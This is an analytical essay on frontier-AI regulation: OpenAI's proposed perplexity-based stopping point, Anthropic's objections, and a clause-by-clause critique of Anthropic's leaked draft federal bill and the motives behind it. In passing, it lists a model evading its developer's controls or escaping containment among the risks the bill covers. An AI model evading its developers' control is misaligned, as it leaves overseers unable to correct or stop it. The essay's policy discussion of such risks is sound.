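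According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019. Its loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not cross the first limit until their AI monitoring methods had reached a definite milestone.

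Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two objections. One objection was that each company measures its loss on its own private code, so the scales are not comparable. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and the limit is a loss of 0.76. One company's code has many unusual passages, and its model scores 0.80. The other company's code is repetitive and easy to predict, and its model scores 0.72. The first company may keep going and the second has to stop, although neither model is more dangerous.

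Kaplan also objected that Pachocki's measure applies only to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan argued that companies facing a limit on pretraining alone would do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". He pointed to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, that both have a loss of about 0.904. On Anthropic's internal index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

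An outsider could easily attribute both positions to self-interest. OpenAI proposed perplexity, a score that it had used for years and would calculate itself. Kaplan's reply recommended placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which Anthropic had already accepted. Each company would be asking its rival to do what it was already doing itself, as the former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that large companies do. But a legislator could not judge from this whether perplexity is a good measure.

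Readers can accept Kaplan's example without much trust in Anthropic. His index comes from Anthropic, but OpenAI published a comparison of the same two models, GPT-4o and o1, in 2024. GPT-4o solved 13 percent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and o1 solved 83 percent. If the two models have the same loss, a limit on loss cannot by itself limit what a model can do.

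Kaplan's forecast that companies would turn to a more dangerous method is harder to check, because it depends on how they would respond to a rule that does not yet exist and on what Anthropic has seen in its own training. Anthropic's interest is also unclear, because a limit on pretraining would favour whichever company was better at reinforcement learning, and outsiders do not know which company that is. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) adds that perplexity would be only part of the basis for the limits, so OpenAI could accept Kaplan's point and add a test of the finished model.

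Testing every company's model on the same code would solve the problem of separate scales. The code would have to be new each time and stay secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. Somebody other than the companies would need to write it, keep it and run the test. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier.

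## Testing one proposal: Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026

No bill yet contained the limit that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about, but Anthropic had drafted legislation for some of its other ideas and shown it privately to a few congressional offices. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports that Politico wrote about the confidential draft on 16 October 2026 and that Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating it. Claims about why Anthropic wants a federal law can now be checked against actual clauses.

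### What the draft would do

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government stop the release or use of a frontier model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

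Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess the companies and their models. A company could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found that a listed risk was imminent would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

Commerce could not then order the company to stop. It would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other "department, agency, or officer" could suspend a model. Hashim adds that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators.

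The companies would also have to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to Commerce. In return, federal law would override state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. States could still enforce their laws on child safety and civil rights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

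### The objections and Anthropic's replies

Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The draft can also be compared with Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June set out the framework that the company later tried to turn into a bill.

| Question | Anthropic's June framework | October draft | FRONTIER Act |
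|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the evaluators? | Governments and industry set standards | They certify themselves | Evaluators face outside requirements |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | The government, with more power than any bill then in Congress offered | A judge, if Commerce proves its case | The government |
| What happens to state law? | States keep their laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | States lose some safety laws and the power to suspend a model | States lose some safety laws but can still suspend a model |

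The draft is weaker than the other two on all three questions, but Hashim thought it better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and the use of AI to automate AI research.

The pre-emption clause drew some of the angriest criticism. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that the clause would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court to block a frontier model. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had long accepted pre-emption only in return for a very strong federal standard. He said the draft would let states protect children and whistleblowers and let people sue under state common law. But he conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's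 ability to shut down a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered Cimino's statement point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He objected that the draft was not a very strong federal standard. Anthropic's own framework supports his objection, since Anthropic asked there for standards for evaluators and the draft has none.

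Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace or a chemical poses an urgent danger. Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary harms, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He pointed out that under the workplace safety law a judge can order a halt before the employer has heard of the case. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

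Cimino defended the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people on the grounds that Anthropic took them from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. California's SB 53 uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report, so setting them high saves companies some paperwork. But the draft uses them to determine when anyone can stop a model, and high thresholds there leave the public exposed to every smaller disaster.

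陈 (2026), in the Chinese business analysis *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, objected that no AI accident disclosed so far would have met the draft's threshold. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the draft concerns the harm a model could do, and an incident that caused little damage could still reveal a risk of much greater harm.

Critics also said the draft would be hard to improve once Congress had passed it. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as needed.

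### Amodei's later account

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for federal legislation that, unlike the draft, would leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that a company should remain liable for harm caused by its carelessness even if it complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

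A week later Amodei explained the October draft in a post, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) translated in full. Some congressional offices had asked to see the June framework in legal language, he wrote, and he told his team to go ahead. He admitted that the team should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that its pre-emption was too broad. He said he had not read it, because the company was not seriously pushing to pass it. If it had been, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with legislators.

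This is hard to reconcile with the company's first response in October, when a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company may have been endorsing the policies and not the wording, but the offices that received the draft had only the wording to go by. If Congress had passed the bill, its excessive pre-emption would have displaced the same state laws whether Anthropic had intended that or overlooked it.

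Amodei also defended the court route. He argued that an agency tends to be more rigorous when it has to explain its decisions to a court, and that one with unlimited power to block models, though it sounds stricter, may become lax because it never has to justify itself. He acknowledged that this argument looks like a defence of Anthropic's interests and that the company is not free of bias, but asked critics not to dismiss it automatically.

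Anthropic's motives should not count against its argument, because legislators can check the argument against the records of other regulators. Even if the argument is right, it supports only part of the draft. Congress could require an agency to give its reasons to a judge who gives some weight to its expertise. It could also make a company prove that its model is safe, as it does with new drugs.

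As of early December, Amodei did not know whether Anthropic would draft more legislative language. He suggested it might instead offer an informal framework, and support other people's bills or propose amendments to them depending on how well the bills matched it.

### Which clauses a profit motive would predict

Saying only that Anthropic wants to make money predicts nothing about the bill, because a company can profit from strict rules that burden its rivals or from lax rules that leave it alone. The table separates these two motives and lists clauses a reader would expect from each.

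| Clause | Motive that predicts it | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required before any release | Keeping rivals out | No |
| Duties for small developers | Keeping rivals out | Probably not |
| Demanding standards for evaluators | Keeping rivals out | No |
| Security duties with high fixed costs | Keeping rivals out | Yes |
| Heavy burden of proof on the government | Avoiding restraint | Yes |
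| No state power to suspend a model | Avoiding restraint | Yes |
| Protection from lawsuits | Avoiding restraint | No |

The entry for small developers is based on the June framework, which covered only companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. 陈 counts five companies that meet these criteria: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

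The theory that Anthropic wanted to keep rivals out therefore correctly predicts one of four clauses, and a company worried about thieves stealing its models would have written that clause too. The theory that it wanted to avoid restraint correctly predicts two of three. The third, protection from lawsuits, is missing from the draft, which kept state liability law in place. That protection would be worth a great deal to a company that expects its products to become dangerous.

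Other motives could also explain the clauses that fit. On 12 June, according to Fudan University, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Politico reported that officials and company executives settled the matter in a series of hurried phone calls, and that the episode worried others in the industry. Any company in that position, even one that cared a great deal about safety, might want a judge to check the government's actions against it. Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company protecting itself after being targeted by a capricious government.

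Pre-emption is even weaker evidence of what Anthropic wanted, because politicians wanted it too. LawAI, a legal research group, says Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support an AI bill that displaced state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that his and Trahan's first draft would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. The clause in Anthropic's draft that would stop states from suspending models is more revealing, because the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

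The draft would also burden Anthropic, which would have to pay evaluators, run a security programme that outsiders could question, and accept that a judge might stop one of its releases. But California and New York already require safety frameworks and reports on new models, so Anthropic would have those duties without the bill. A legislator weighing the company's sacrifices should count only the duties the bill would add, minus any state duties it would remove.

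### An explanation that fits every bill

Sacks used Anthropic's commercial interest to explain strict proposals, and Hashim used it to explain a weak one. 陈 uses both explanations for one document, arguing that the draft constrains the government and also makes it expensive for latecomers to enter the market. The text supports the first claim better than the second, which is hard to reconcile with 陈's own remark that the threshold exempts most startups.

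An explanation this flexible is weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company that only wants money is equally likely to draft a strict bill or a lax one, because it might profit from either. A public-spirited company drafts a strict bill with probability 0.6 and a lax one with probability 0.4, since it sometimes compromises to get a bill passed. The first company is then only 1.25 times as likely as the second to draft a lax bill. Someone who started at 0.50 would raise her probability that the company only wanted money to 0.56 after a lax draft and lower it to 0.45 after a strict one, so she would learn little about the motive from either.

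A draft bill can support the more specific claim that the company wants to avoid restraint, because a different draft would have counted against it. If a company with that motive drafts a lax bill with probability 0.9 and a strict one with probability 0.1, a lax draft raises her belief in the motive from 0.50 to 0.69. A strict draft would have lowered it to 0.14.

None of this shows whether the bill is good. To judge that, she has to ask whether she was more likely to hear the accusation if the bill was bad than if it was good. In either case, someone was nearly certain to say that Anthropic would profit from its own bill, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It is stronger evidence if the critic would not have made it against a better bill. Hashim and Mowshowitz do fairly well on this test, because both said the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects.

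Anthropic's defence, that it always seeks the strictest law that could pass, has the same weakness as the accusation, in that it would fit almost any draft. The company could cite a strict bill as evidence of its principles and a weak one as evidence of its realism. Nobody outside the company can tell how strong a bill could have passed in October 2026.

In October, Calvin listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including its huge purchases of computing power, its weakened safety commitments and the draft bill. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, such as blocking risky questions about biology and supporting export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these had been costly, though he thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them. Amodei remarked that a critic could suggest an ulterior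 motive for each decision. He was right, but a legislator should not count such a list in the bill's favour either. Strict biology filters are good evidence that a company will sometimes give up money for safety, but they have no bearing on whether a judge should defer to the Commerce Department.

Both the cynical and the admiring account of Anthropic's motives can explain the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites Reuters for these figures and for an 8 percent rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement. A cynic can say that investors expect the rule to hurt rivals more, and an admirer can say that no company could wait that long unless its rivals did too, but one day's share price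 cannot show which of them is right. The value of the longer wait depends on what evaluators could find out in 60 days that they could not in 14.

### Objections that stand whoever wrote the text

Someone could cut Anthropic's name off the draft and still raise most of the objections that matter.

The rule on paying evaluators has a gap. A company may not make this year's payment depend on the result, but it may hire someone else next year. If one evaluator's report delays a release by two months and another's reports never do, the second will tend to get more work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Congress could let Commerce license the evaluators or assign them to companies at random. The FRONTIER Act could have the same flaw if its standards were loose, and the flaw would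 be just as serious.

As Politico reported it, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the evaluator completes the assessment. An evaluator who spots a danger in the second week of a three-month assessment would therefore have no deadline until the end of it. Starting the clock when the evaluator finds the danger would fix this with almost no burden on anyone.

The instructions to the judge are lopsided. A judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin noted that the judge would not be told to consider the harm of leaving it unblocked. Anthropic could answer that the judge would already have found an imminent risk of a catastrophe by then. But suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of causing $20 billion in damage, and blocking it would cost $400 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the order is worth its cost, but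 a judge told to consider only the $400 million might refuse it.

The draft's effect on other federal powers is also unclear. Cimino said it would not replace the government's national security authorities or export controls. But according to Politico, the text forbids any other part of the government from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, and the June export controls had in effect shut down two models. Perhaps export controls would survive as long as officials used them only to restrict foreign access. A sentence listing the remaining powers would settle the question, and a company that agreed with Cimino's reading would lose nothing by accepting such a list.

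Some of the criticism does depend on who wrote the bill. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, charged that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about enforcement against everyone. That charge concerns the company's priorities and may be correct, but a judge applying the law would have to reach the same decision whether or not it is true.

### What the leak changed

How much readers learned from the leak depended on what they already knew. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had written the bill could reason as Mark Neely, a business adviser in Sydney, did a week later. Neely (2026), who believed that nobody had published the full text, warned in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a regulated company tends to set requirements it can meet, and that the numbers were now coming from the people building the models.

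He was wrong about the numbers, which California's legislators had already enacted, but he was right to expect the important drafting in the definitions, the burden of proof and the rules on who could apply to the court. The burden of proof and the provision that only Commerce could apply were among the clauses that most troubled people who had read the draft. Knowing the author helped him choose which clauses to check, but not predict what he would find in them.

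Someone who had trusted Anthropic because of its reputation had more to revise. She might have treated the company as a Firm B, which gains when the public gains, and let its endorsement raise her confidence that a bill was good from 0.50 to 0.80. If the leak made her think the company was equally likely to be a Firm A or a Firm B, its next endorsement should raise her confidence from 0.50 to only about 0.61, because a Firm A backs profitable rules whether they are good or bad.

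A reader who expected a plan to crush startups should also have revised her view, because the draft required no licence, set no demanding standards for evaluators, and probably exempted small developers. She could have concluded that her theory was wrong, or at least that it did not apply to this bill. If she instead decided that the motive must have been to avoid regulation, and remained just as confident that she could read the company's motives, she was protecting her opinion of Anthropic from the evidence.

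Learning that Anthropic wrote the bill should have changed little for someone who had already read it. She would have found the self-certifying evaluators and the one-sided instructions to the judge, and holding Anthropic's interest against the bill as well would count the same faults twice. Knowing the author could still lead her to reread clauses she had passed over. The ban on suspensions by other agencies might look like a way to simplify administration until she remembered what Commerce had done to the company in June. She would still have to decide whether one agency or several should have the power to suspend, and her answer would apply equally to OpenAI, Google and Meta.
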